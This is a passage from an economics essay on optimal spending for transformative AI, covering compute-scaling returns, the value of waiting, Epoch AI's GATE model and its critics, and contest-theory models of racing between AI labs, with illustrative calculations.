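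Only a government can fully count security as a return, and security has no market price. Part of its value depends on staying ahead of rival states, and imitation erodes that lead too. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind the closed leaders in cyber capabilities. A government could protect its lead by restricting access, but its citizens would then lose some of the cheap AI that made the public return so large.

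## What each tenfold increase in training compute is worth

A $62 trillion prize makes almost any outlay look small. As in the earlier choice between $300 billion and $1 trillion, though, what matters is how much the extra money adds. A larger budget is worthwhile only if

*added probability of success × present value of success × capture share > added cost*

Estimates of the compute that transformative AI requires differ by many factors of ten, so it is convenient to apply this test to one tenfold increase at a time.

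### How much probability a factor of ten adds

A forecaster who doesn't know how much compute transformative AI requires can assign probabilities to a range of possible requirements. A larger budget then raises the chance of success by the probability that the requirement falls between the amount of compute that could be bought with the smaller budget and the amount that could be bought with the larger one.

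In the running example, suppose that $0.1 trillion buys slightly too little compute, and that the amount required is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next five orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in compute then adds 20 percentage points to the chance of having enough. Raising spending from $0.1 trillion to $1 trillion costs $0.9 trillion and adds $12.4 trillion of expected value for the world. An owner with a 5 percent share of that value can expect $0.62 trillion, which is less than the cost, while an owner with a 10 percent share can expect $1.24 trillion. The break-even share is 7.3 percent. These figures and those in the tables below are illustrations, not forecasts.

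The next step, from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, adds the same 20 points but costs $9 trillion. An owner would have to keep 73 percent of the gain to recover that cost.

A developer can also stop partway through a factor of ten. If the probability is even across orders of magnitude, the best budget is

*best budget = probability per factor of ten ÷ 2.3 × present value of success × capture share*

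where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of ten. At 20 points per factor of ten, the best budget is about 9 percent of what success would be worth to the owner.

| Capture share | Best budget for the whole attempt | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.11 trillion | 0.3% |
| 5% | $0.27 trillion | 0.9% |
| 10% | $0.54 trillion | 1.7% |
| 20% | $1.08 trillion | 3.4% |
| 100% (the world as a whole) | $5.4 trillion | 17% |

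An owner with a 5 percent share should therefore spend more than $100 billion but far less than $1 trillion. Even with a 10 percent share, spending the full $1 trillion makes a profit overall but loses money on the last $460 billion.

The width of the range of possible compute requirements matters as much as the size of the payoff. If the requirement were equally likely to lie anywhere in the thirteen orders of magnitude between Cotra's lowest and highest estimates, each tenfold increase in compute would add less than 8 percentage points to the probability of success, and the break-even share for the $1 trillion attempt would be 19 percent. If the requirement had to lie within the next three orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase would add 33 points, and the break-even share would fall to 4.4 percent.

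Effective compute (compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) has already covered some of Cotra's range. According to Astral Codex Ten, GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020, and effective compute then grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold Cotra expected. Five years of growth at that rate is a factor of 140,000, which brings the largest training runs to the equivalent of about 10^28 operations with 2020 algorithms, close to her lowest estimate. Since the models of 2025 didn't transform the economy, the probability she put on the lowest requirements should now shift to higher ones.

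It's also possible that no amount of compute would be enough with current methods. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats compute as the main driver of progress, but says nobody knows how much more scaling human-level AI would take or whether it also needs major algorithmic advances. A 50% chance that scale alone will never work would halve the 20 points and double the break-even share.

### Diminishing returns

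Scaling laws describe the effect of more compute. The best known concerns a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. A paper led by the physicist Jared Kaplan found that loss falls as a power law in compute, model size and data, as Buteau recounts in *Lessons from Jared Kaplan*. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, the cut is 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

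A small fall in loss can go with a large gain in ability, so these returns may be better than they look. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that implies about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and the relationship has stayed close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that frontier scores have recently risen by 14 points a year from all causes combined.

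Each tenfold increase in training compute has therefore added roughly the same number of points, and the return per dollar has fallen. Going from $100 billion to $1 trillion should add as many points as going from $10 billion to $100 billion, but cost ten times as much.

Equal steps on the index needn't be equally useful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical model behind the index, in which an AI's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap between the AI's capability and the test's difficulty. Extra capability raises the score very little when the test is far too hard, a lot when it is within reach, and very little again once the AI passes nearly everything. If paid work behaves the same way, a 15-point gain could let AI take on a whole occupation or barely affect it.

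Spending more on a bigger pretraining run may also be the wrong choice. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and reinforcement learning then trains it to solve problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's data: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 vs. 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's capability index (137 vs. 149). Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that open-weight reasoning models with the same loss still improved about half as fast as the open frontier.

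According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute because post-training was a better use of money at the time.

### The case for waiting

A developer that fails with $100 billion can try again when the same money buys more. The test so far leaves out this possibility, which is the most serious objection to a very large budget.

Suppose that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware delivers 1.4 times as much per dollar. A given budget then buys 4.2 times as much effective compute each year, and ten times as much after 1.6 years. If $1 trillion would be enough today, $100 billion will be enough 1.6 years from now. The extra $900 billion buys only the time in between, which is worth

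*$62 trillion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.10^1.6) ≈ $8.8 trillion*

to the world. An owner with a 5 percent share gets $0.44 trillion, about half of the added cost. Even a 10 percent share falls slightly short.

That calculation assumes the developer knows that $1 trillion will be enough. If the chance is 20 percent, the expected value of the head start is $1.8 trillion to the world and $0.09 trillion to an owner with a 5 percent share. The amount needed could also lie anywhere between the two budgets, which would cut the average head start by about half and the world's expected gain to about $0.9 trillion. On these assumptions, the world barely recovers the added cost of a single large attempt, ignoring the cost of repeated $100 billion attempts, and a private owner loses nearly all of the extra money. The calculation also leaves out the risk that a rival builds transformative AI first while a private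 owner waits.

The result depends on how fast the same money buys more. Hardware is the easier part to measure. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Cotra had assumed the equivalent of 32 percent. The measured gain was about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100 percent a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

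Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also estimate threefold in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives tenfold including post-training, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. At the low end, Gundlach gets 1.6-fold in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* by holding data and model size fixed. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls.

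This table applies each rate to the example, with hardware improving 1.49-fold a year and success certain at $1 trillion.

| Source of the algorithmic rate | Yearly gain | Wait for a tenfold gain | Value of the head start to the world | Value at a 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 2.7 years | $13.8 trillion | $0.69 trillion |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3× | 1.5 years | $8.5 trillion | $0.42 trillion |
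| Epoch AI | 10× | 0.9 years | $4.8 trillion | $0.24 trillion |
| MIRI | 60× | 0.5 years | $3.0 trillion | $0.15 trillion |

The owner with a 5 percent share does not recover $0.9 trillion at any of these rates. The 60-fold rate probably overstates how fast a frontier developer would gain by waiting, because matching an existing model is easier than building the first one.

All of these estimates rely on poor data, since labs rarely publish how much compute they use. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that people tend to overestimate it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 operations each, and many took far less. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that the strongest models may still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.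 But if outsiders have been overestimating the compute behind recent models, they have probably been underestimating algorithmic progress, and delaying the spending would sacrifice less than they thought.

A large budget also takes time to spend. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between deciding to build a cluster and having it. On that basis, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend alone suggests. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) thought trillion-dollar training runs were possible by the end of the decade. If a tenfold larger budget saves a year and a half but takes an extra year to turn into working hardware, the net saving is about six months.

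### Whether algorithms would improve without the spending

The standard reply is that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. Small experiments can't always replace large ones, because many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one.

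Some improvements also bring most of their benefit only at large scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that compute. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, but extrapolating five orders of magnitude further, to 10^23, gives a factor of more than 20,000. Most of that total came from two innovations. If that figure is even roughly right, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady flow of new ideas comes from a few old ones that become more effective as compute grows.

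Whitfill and colleagues forecast the length of tasks that AI can complete, using a model in which spending on compute also produces algorithmic progress. Since both compute and task length grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that growth in one must be proportional to growth in the other. Slower growth in spending would therefore slow both algorithmic progress and the growth in task length. The model assumes that AI could not speed up software research without more compute, and experimental support for the model is limited.

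If waiting cut algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.6-fold a year, the wait for a tenfold gain would grow from 1.5 to 2.7 years, and avoiding that wait would be worth $13.8 trillion to the world instead of $8.5 trillion. This strengthens the case for the industry as a whole to keep spending, but much less so for a single firm, which can skip a round of spending and adopt the methods its rivals discover.

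It is also an argument for buying compute for experiments rather than for one enormous run. Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. Meanwhile, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. Recent progress is therefore compatible with individual runs staying modest, but there is no recent example of progress continuing after total compute stopped growing.

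### From capability to output

Putting a dollar value on 15 index points requires the elasticity of output to capability, which is the percentage by which output rises when capability rises by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence of this elasticity, because AI's measured contribution to GDP is still small relative to its measured abilities. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years.

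The example gets around this gap by assuming that AI development earns the full $62 trillion if it succeeds and nothing if it falls short. If value instead rises gradually, each tenfold increase in compute earns part of that sum, and a budget too small to reach transformative AI still produces something valuable.

Revenue gives a rough idea of the gradual case. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year while the frontier rose 14 points a year, so each point has come with about 8 percent more revenue. At that rate, the 15 points from a tenfold increase in compute would come with slightly more than three times the revenue. At today's prices that compute costs ten times as much, so revenue would grow more slowly than cost with every tenfold increase. This is only a correlation, and revenue also grew because more people learned to use the products.

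More capable AI can also speed up AI research, which would make each tenfold increase in compute worth more than its direct effect. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for progress to keep accelerating with no further growth in compute or staff, each additional index point would have to raise research effort by 15 percent. Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to 9 percent per point over the 16 points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues consider even this too high, though they think the effect is growing.

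Even below the threshold, the feedback loop amplifies an initial gain in effective compute. With their inputs, each gain eventually leads to another 0.585 times as large (6.5 × 0.09), and together they add up to 2.4 times the original. One order of magnitude of compute would therefore eventually become 2.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute. The total would be smaller if experiments ran short of compute or good ideas ran out. The gains might also be concentrated in narrow skills, such as optimizing code, that help AI research much more than the wider economy.

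### Income from serving models

The $0.9 trillion overstates the net cost, because a developer can rent out or use its chips when they aren't training. Epoch AI expects the compute a model uses to serve customers over its lifetime to be comparable to the compute used to train it. If the developer spends half of the added outlay on serving customers and earns back exactly that amount, the net cost falls to $0.45 trillion, and the break-even share in the simple test falls from 7.3 to 3.6 percent. An owner with a 5 percent share would then make money on the full $1 trillion attempt.

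This income doesn't depend on the attempt succeeding, so it needs no discount for the chance of failure. It should include only sales of models that fall short of transformative AI, since the capture share already covers sales of transformative AI itself. Nor is this income enough to overcome the objection about waiting. With success uncertain, the head start was worth at most $0.09 trillion to the same owner, far less than $0.45 trillion, so serving models would have to recover nearly the whole outlay to justify going early.

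These sums are large compared with the current market. If chips last two years, earning back $0.45 trillion requires $225 billion a year in revenue after running costs. Anthropic's expected revenue for the second quarter of 2026 is equivalent to about $44 billion a year. If that tripled every year, it would reach $225 billion in about a year and a half, though revenue after running costs would take longer to get there.

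In the meantime, the steep fall in prices that Gundlach and colleagues measured means that a cluster can keep its income only if its owner keeps putting better or cheaper models on it. Research also uses chips that could otherwise earn revenue from customers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

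## What a social planner would spend: the GATE model

In Epoch AI's GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), released in March 2025, AI takes over tasks gradually, and the extra output funds more AI. The calculations so far have instead treated transformative AI as a single prize, won or lost in one attempt. Under GATE's default settings, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 is the $25 trillion mentioned earlier, roughly a quarter of world output.

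The paper *GATE* (2025) works out what a social planner would do, meaning an imagined decision-maker who controls the whole economy and maximizes everyone's welfare. The planner is in the same position as an investor who keeps 100 percent of the gain. In the earlier example, that investor's best budget was $5.4 trillion for the whole attempt, while GATE's planner spends nearly five times as much in the first year.

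### From money to output

The planner can buy chips, pay for research into better chips, or pay for research into better algorithms. All three raise effective compute. Better algorithms get more out of every chip the planner already owns, while better chip designs only help with new purchases. Research has steeply diminishing returns, so doubling yearly research spending makes efficiency improve only about 10 percent faster.

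Chips cost more the faster the planner adds them, because chip factories take around two years to build and rely on specialized suppliers. The default settings imply the following prices.

| Chips added in a year, relative to the existing stock | Average cost, relative to the normal price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |

A planner in a hurry therefore gets much less compute than the size of the budget suggests.

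GATE then links compute to the share of tasks that AI can do. At the start, the largest training run has used 5 × 10^25 operations, and AI can do about 10 percent of all tasks. By default, that share begins to rise at around 10^30.5 operations of effective compute and reaches 100 percent at 10^36.5, a figure that Epoch AI took from Cotra's forecast. Between those two points, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 percentage points. Letting an AI work on a problem for longer can replace up to two and a half orders of magnitude of training compute, but it makes the task more expensive to run.

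Compute that the planner doesn't use for training runs "digital workers". For the hardest tasks, one digital worker needs about 10^24 operations a year, or roughly $1 million of chips at the model's starting prices. The easiest tasks need a billion times less. Digital and human workers together supply the economy's labor, and

*output = constant × labor^0.65 × ordinary capital^0.35*

Tasks that AI can't do yet hold back the total, as in the earlier discussion of bottlenecks. Each year the planner divides the output:

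*output = consumption + ordinary capital + chips + chip research + algorithm research*

The planner chooses the split that gives households the most satisfaction over time. A dollar of consumption counts for less if it comes later or if people are already rich. By a standard formula, this amounts to discounting future gains at a yearly rate of

*5% + 1.45 × growth in consumption per person*

If consumption per person grows 20 percent a year, GATE's discount rate is 34 percent, so the model avoids the mistake of valuing explosive growth at today's rates.

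Epoch AI says that four settings matter most. Two are the amount of compute needed to automate everything and the range of compute over which most of the automation happens. The other two are the returns to hardware and software research. A 1 percent increase in research effort eventually makes hardware about 5.2 percent more efficient and software about 1.25 percent more efficient. All four settings are highly uncertain. Epoch AI considers anything from 10^33 to 10^41 operations plausible for the compute needed to automate everything.

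### Why so much comes before any return

The $25 trillion is 24 percent of world output. The world saves only about 27 percent of its output, so AI would take nearly all of those savings. By the model's figures, wear and tear on ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, costs about $29 trillion a year. The planner therefore has to cut consumption, let some of that capital wear out without replacing it, or both. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, describes a shift of resources from ordinary capital to chip factories and data centers while AI still produces little.

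Potlogea and Ho explain the early spending by the value of reaching full automation sooner, given how much the world pays its workers. As an illustration, suppose full automation is worth $50 trillion a year and extra spending brings it forward from six years away to five. At a 10 percent discount rate, that extra year is worth about $31 trillion today, so spending $25 trillion to get it would be worthwhile even if nothing else changed.

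Rapid expansion is expensive, which also favors an early start. If the planner waited until AI was close to automating most tasks, it would have to buy an enormous number of chips at once, at many times the normal price. Starting early spreads the purchases over more years.

The planner also has two advantages that no investor has. First, in the default version, the planner knows how much compute it takes to automate each task, and that enough compute will automate every task. Second, the planner counts all the benefits, whoever receives them.

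### Testing the $25 trillion

Potlogea and Ho checked how much the result depends on those advantages. Research often benefits people who didn't pay for it, so GATE has an optional "R&D wedge" that makes the planner undervalue research. They set the wedge to 10, which means the planner counts only a tenth of each research dollar when predicting its effect, and initial investment barely changed.

This is weak evidence that investors would spend nearly as much as a planner. The wedge applies only to research, so the planner still counts everything that its chips produce. Even for research the wedge is fairly mild, because returns diminish so steeply in the model that counting only a tenth of the spending lowers the expected rate of improvement by just 28 percent. A firm that captures 5 percent of the value loses the other 95 percent on chips as well as research.

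Uncertainty had a larger effect. Potlogea and Ho kept the wedge and added a 50 percent chance that AI would never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks. Initial investment fell from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, or roughly $16 trillion. It didn't fall further partly because automating even 30 percent of tasks is very valuable in GATE, so the planner still earns a lot in the bad case. In the all-or-nothing example, a failed attempt at transformative AI earned only the income from serving weaker models.

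In this test the planner's fear is also unfounded, because the simulation always goes on to full automation. The result measures how much the planner's doubt reduces spending, but not how badly an economy would fare if it spent $16 trillion and automation then stalled at 30 percent.

### What the model leaves out

Potlogea and Ho consider GATE's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance at about one in a thousand. Benzell reasons that, without new physical equipment, AI could take over the work that people can do remotely, which is perhaps a quarter of all work. For growth to pass 20 percent so soon, AI would have to take over practically all of that quarter at once.

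Benzell and Fradkin also object that the online version of the model doesn't let users describe a world without a takeoff. Benzell entered the highest compute requirement it allowed, 10^41 operations, and world growth still reached 10 percent a year within a decade. When Fradkin narrowed the range of compute over which automation happens, the surge in output moved from 2027 to 2028. Fradkin found that sensitivity suspicious, since nobody knows the right value.

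Much of the speed comes from leaving out physical obstacles. GATE assumes that software can replace a person at any task once there is enough compute, but mining or cleaning would also take robots. Epoch AI gave this as one reason the model's early spending, which the announcement put at 20 percent of world output, is unrealistic. Benzell thinks full automation would mean replacing practically all of today's physical capital, and Fradkin points out that the world hasn't finished switching to electric cars. The model also leaves out the slow spread of new technology and the supply of training data. The paper cites research finding that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. GATE doesn't include this limit, though better algorithms would get around part of it.

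The economist Ben Golub reviewed the paper for Epoch AI and recommended publishing it. He praised its treatment of hardware, software and bottlenecks, but thought its predictions might be fragile because, in the model, people and AI always complement each other to the same degree. In reality, an AI that starts out helping experienced staff might later manage or replace them.

If markets were complete enough for inventors to charge everyone who benefits from their research, competing firms would make the same choices as GATE's planner. Real markets aren't like that, so Golub suggested adding taxes, subsidies and other distortions to the model to see how they would change investment over time. Some distortions raise spending. For example, firms in a winner-take-all market may overinvest to secure a future monopoly. Benzell expects rival labs to duplicate each other's training, and would divide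 GATE's training compute by five to allow for five leading labs. Fradkin guesses that the distortions that lower spending are stronger, because developers capture so little of the benefit.

Golub also doubts that the world spends too little on AI research. AI could bring political instability, biological hazards and loss of control over weapons, and developers don't pay for these harms. If the harms are large enough, slowing AI development would be better for society. GATE's planner counts only consumption, so these harms don't reduce the $25 trillion.

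Another weakness is that a single representative household decides how much the whole world saves. As automation moves income from workers to owners of capital, different people will do the saving, and governments can also change total saving by running deficits. Benzell had advised Epoch AI to let users set the saving rate. GATE's planner devotes nearly all of the world's usual savings to AI, so the size of the result depends heavily on how the model determines saving.

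Some critics think GATE's projections are too conservative. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, objected that it effectively leaves out superhuman performance. The model leaves little room for AI to speed up AI research or chip factory construction. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation. It also includes no technical progress outside AI, so AI can't invent better engines or drugs in the model.

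Potlogea and Ho cite this criticism from both sides in the model's defense. They also warn that anyone who keeps adding bottlenecks until the forecasts look reasonable may be forcing the model to give the answer they want. That is a fair point about growth, which still accelerated in all their tests. The point is weaker for the investment figure, which nobody has tested against a low capture share, a shortage of robots or the cost of harms.

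### The gap between GATE and actual spending

The five big technology companies spent $381 billion on capital investment in 2025, so GATE's planner would have spent about 65 times as much. Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations for the gap. Developers may capture only a small part of the benefits. Investors may expect regulation or punitive taxes on their profits, or may not know what it would cost to automate physical work. They may also dislike unfamiliar risks, assume that the future will resemble the past, or copy each other. The model may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho can't say which explanation matters most, but they think the result should make people at least somewhat more inclined to believe that current investment is too low.

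The gap alone can't establish that, because a firm counts only its own profit. In the earlier example, the best budget was proportional to the capture share. If the same rule applied to the $16 trillion from the uncertainty test, an investor with a 5 percent share would spend about $0.8 trillion, close to the five companies' 2026 forecast of $755 billion. The match is partly luck, since GATE doesn't follow that rule and the companies' budgets cover more than AI. Still, a low capture share could account for most of the gap even if GATE were right about everything else.

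In GATE, a 50 percent chance of an early plateau, together with the research wedge, cut the planner's spending by little more than a third. Investors who expected to keep most of the value and shared GATE's other assumptions would therefore need far greater doubt about the technology to spend as little as they did in 2025.

Ordinary growth in 2027 will not refute the model, because the 23 percent forecast assumes that the world spends what the planner would, and it has spent a small fraction of that. Epoch AI describes GATE's outputs as conditional forecasts, considers them more reliable for broad patterns than for exact numbers, and warns that some may contain errors because the software doesn't always find the best solution. The $25 trillion figure is therefore poor evidence for any particular budget, but it is better evidence that, if AI can eventually do nearly all work, 1 percent of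 one country's GDP is not a natural limit on what the world should be willing to spend.

The most useful next version of GATE would replace the planner with competing firms, a change the paper lists as future work. It would also generate wages and interest rates, which economists could compare with market prices long before AI automated most tasks.

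## How rivals push spending up: contest theory

Real AI developers have competitors, unlike GATE's planner and the single owner in the earlier calculations. A firm that expects a rival to build transformative AI first has a reason to spend more than it would alone, even if the extra spending doesn't benefit the rest of the world. Economists study this as a contest, in which every entrant pays its costs whether or not it wins. "Rent dissipation" is the share of the prize that the entrants' combined spending uses up.

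### Four firms and a $3.1 trillion prize

The standard model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who published it in 1980. In a Tullock contest, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent:

*expected profit = (own spending ÷ total spending) × prize − own spending*

A firm should raise its budget until another dollar adds exactly a dollar of expected winnings. With its rivals' budgets fixed, an extra dollar adds

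*prize × rivals' spending ÷ (total spending)²*

If *n* equal firms each spend *x*, a firm's rivals spend (*n* − 1)*x* and the total is *nx*. Setting the expression equal to 1 gives

*each firm's spending = (n − 1)/n² × prize*

*total spending = (n − 1)/n × prize*

In the running example, a firm that kept 5 percent of the $62 trillion gain would earn $3.1 trillion. The table applies the formulas to that prize. Figures calculated from the example are illustrations, not forecasts.

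| Equal rivals | Each spends | Together they spend | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.78 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $0.78 trillion |
| 3 | $0.69 trillion | $2.1 trillion | $0.34 trillion |
| 4 | $0.58 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $0.19 trillion |
| 10 | $0.28 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $0.03 trillion |

Four firms together spend three-quarters of the prize, or about 7 percent of US GDP.

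Each firm is acting sensibly. When the other three spend $1.74 trillion between them, a firm that spends $0.58 trillion has a one-in-four chance of winning and an expected profit of $0.19 trillion. If it spent half as much, it would have a 14 percent chance of winning and an expected profit of $0.15 trillion. If it spent the full $1 trillion of the running example, its chance of winning would rise to 36 percent, but its expected profit would fall to $0.13 trillion, and if it dropped out it would earn nothing.

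All four firms would do better if they all halved their budgets. Each would still have a one-in-four chance of winning, and its expected profit would rise to $0.48 trillion. But if the other three cut back, the remaining firm could raise its expected profit to $0.68 trillion by spending $0.77 trillion. A firm's extra dollar improves its own chance only by reducing the others' chances, and the firm has no reason to count their loss.

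Heads of leading labs have described a similar problem. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount the exchange in *Racing to Ruin*, which models rivals racing even toward a technology that could ruin them all.

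The $2.3 trillion total is based on the assumption that one of the firms is certain to succeed. If the chance that one of them succeeded were 20 percent, regardless of how much they spent, they would be competing for an expected $0.62 trillion and would spend $0.47 trillion together.

### When the highest spender wins

In an all-pay auction, the highest spender takes the whole prize and the others lose what they spent. No fixed budget works, because if a firm's rivals know it will spend $1 trillion, one of them can win by spending slightly more. The firm would then have done better to spend even more or nothing.

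So the firms have to make their spending unpredictable. With two equal firms, each is equally likely to spend any amount up to the full $3.1 trillion. A $1 trillion budget then wins about 32 percent of the time, so its expected winnings are $1 trillion and it breaks even on average, as does any other budget in that range. Neither firm expects a profit, and their expected total spending equals the prize. Both results also hold with more firms, so four would spend an average of $0.78 trillion each. With two firms, the actual total exceeds the prize half the time.

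A more general version of Tullock's formula covers cases in between. It raises each firm's spending to a power before comparing budgets, and over the range discussed here the total becomes

*total spending = power × (n − 1)/n × prize*

A power of 1 gives the ordinary Tullock contest. At a power of 0.5, a firm needs four times a rival's budget to be twice as likely to win, and the four firms spend $1.2 trillion. At 1.33, their combined spending equals the value of the prize.

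The evidence on scaling favors a low power. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a tenfold increase in training compute corresponds to about a year of progress at the frontier. A developer that used 20 percent more training compute than its rivals would therefore gain only about a month. Better research or luck could easily outweigh that lead. The all-pay auction fits only if a month's lead is enough to win everything, as it might be if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

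### What the race is worth to everyone else

In a research race, spending more lets a firm finish sooner. A firm that finishes one day ahead of its rivals can take the whole prize, but the world gets the technology only one day sooner. In the example, that day is worth about $16 billion to the world, while winning is worth $3.1 trillion to the firm. A firm can therefore profit from spending far more on the race than its earlier finish is worth to society.

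In 1980, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz found that when firms compete in research, each may spend less than the ideal amount for a single project while the industry as a whole spends more than the ideal, because the firms duplicate each other's work. Fudenberg and Koh place this analysis among the early models that relate market structure to the speed of research, in which each firm makes a single investment choice.

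For AI, a low capture share pulls the other way, since it gives every firm too little reason to invest. Combining Tullock's rule with the earlier rule for the best budget shows which effect is larger:

*total spending = prize × [(n − 1)/n × s + (1/n) × d ÷ 2.3]*

Here *s* is the chance that anyone succeeds at that level of total spending, and *d* is how much each tenfold increase in spending adds to that chance. With one firm, the formula reduces to the earlier rule. The next table sets *d* to 20 percentage points, starting from $0.1 trillion, and assumes that a dollar adds equally to the chance of success whichever firm spends it.

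| Share of the gain the winner keeps | One owner without rivals spends | Four rivals together spend |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.54 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 20% | $1.1 trillion | $3.0 trillion |
| 31% | $1.7 trillion | $5.4 trillion |

The best budget for the world as a whole was $5.4 trillion. On these assumptions, four rivals spend too little if the winner can keep less than about 31 percent of the gain, and too much if it can keep more. At the shares that look realistic, rivalry partly corrects underinvestment.

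Rivalry corrects underspending inefficiently, though. Four rivals splitting $5.4 trillion equally would each spend $1.35 trillion. If their attempts duplicate each other, so that all succeed or all fail, the chance of success is 23 percent, compared with 35 percent for one attempt with the whole budget.

### The BIS estimate of overinvestment

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a paper by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, applies contest theory to the present boom. In the model, firms compete for a few dominant positions in a "winner-take-most" market. Each firm commits more capital than the technology's social return justifies, because part of what it gains comes at its rivals' expense. Firms also rush to invest early to get a head start, giving up some of the value of waiting. They finance the investment partly with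 debt and with stakes in one another.

The boom can last only if the technology then turns out to be highly productive. If it doesn't, firms have to sell specialized AI hardware when few others want it, and firms with more debt lose more. A larger boom therefore ends in a deeper bust, and one firm's failure can spread to others, especially if a few firms dominate the network of financial ties.

Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model with company accounts and disclosed deals. According to the summary of *The AI investment race*, investment exceeds the socially efficient level by about 50 percent under a conservative baseline, and reaches about three times the efficient level when demand is less elastic.

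The effect of extra capacity depends on elasticity. New data centers mostly serve demand that nobody was meeting if a small price cut brings in many new customers, and mostly take customers from other firms' data centers if it brings in few. If the $755 billion that the five large technology companies are forecast to spend in 2026 were 1.5 times the efficient amount, the efficient amount would be about $500 billion, or 1.6 percent of US GDP. If it were three times, the figure would be about $250 billion, or 0.8 percent. The conversion is rough because the companies' budgets include things other than AI.

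BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) uses the same contest model to test how exposed the sector is. It considers cumulative AI investment of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030, and measures the sector's surplus as revenue minus capital expenditure and debt service. The surplus shrinks as firms invest more, and can turn negative if AI is half as productive as they expected and some of the financing unwinds.

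That measure of surplus excludes everything customers gain beyond the price they pay. If the working paper's "efficient level" excludes it too, the paper shows that firms are investing more than is good for them collectively, but they could still be investing too little for the world. Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture about 2 percent of the value of their innovations suggests how large the omitted part could be.

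Accounts and deals record what firms spend and owe, but the size of the excess depends on how much another billion dollars improves a firm's chance of dominating the market, which they don't record. Rungcharoenkitkul, quoted in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* (2026), accepts that potential demand is vast and could justify a substantial expansion. The warning applies to the extent that contest motives influence investment decisions.

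### Progress that devalues rivals' models

Tullock's contest happens once, but AI developers have to keep competing. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, treat a developer's accumulated model capability as a stock of capital:

*change in capability = new capability from compute and data − depreciation rate × existing capability*

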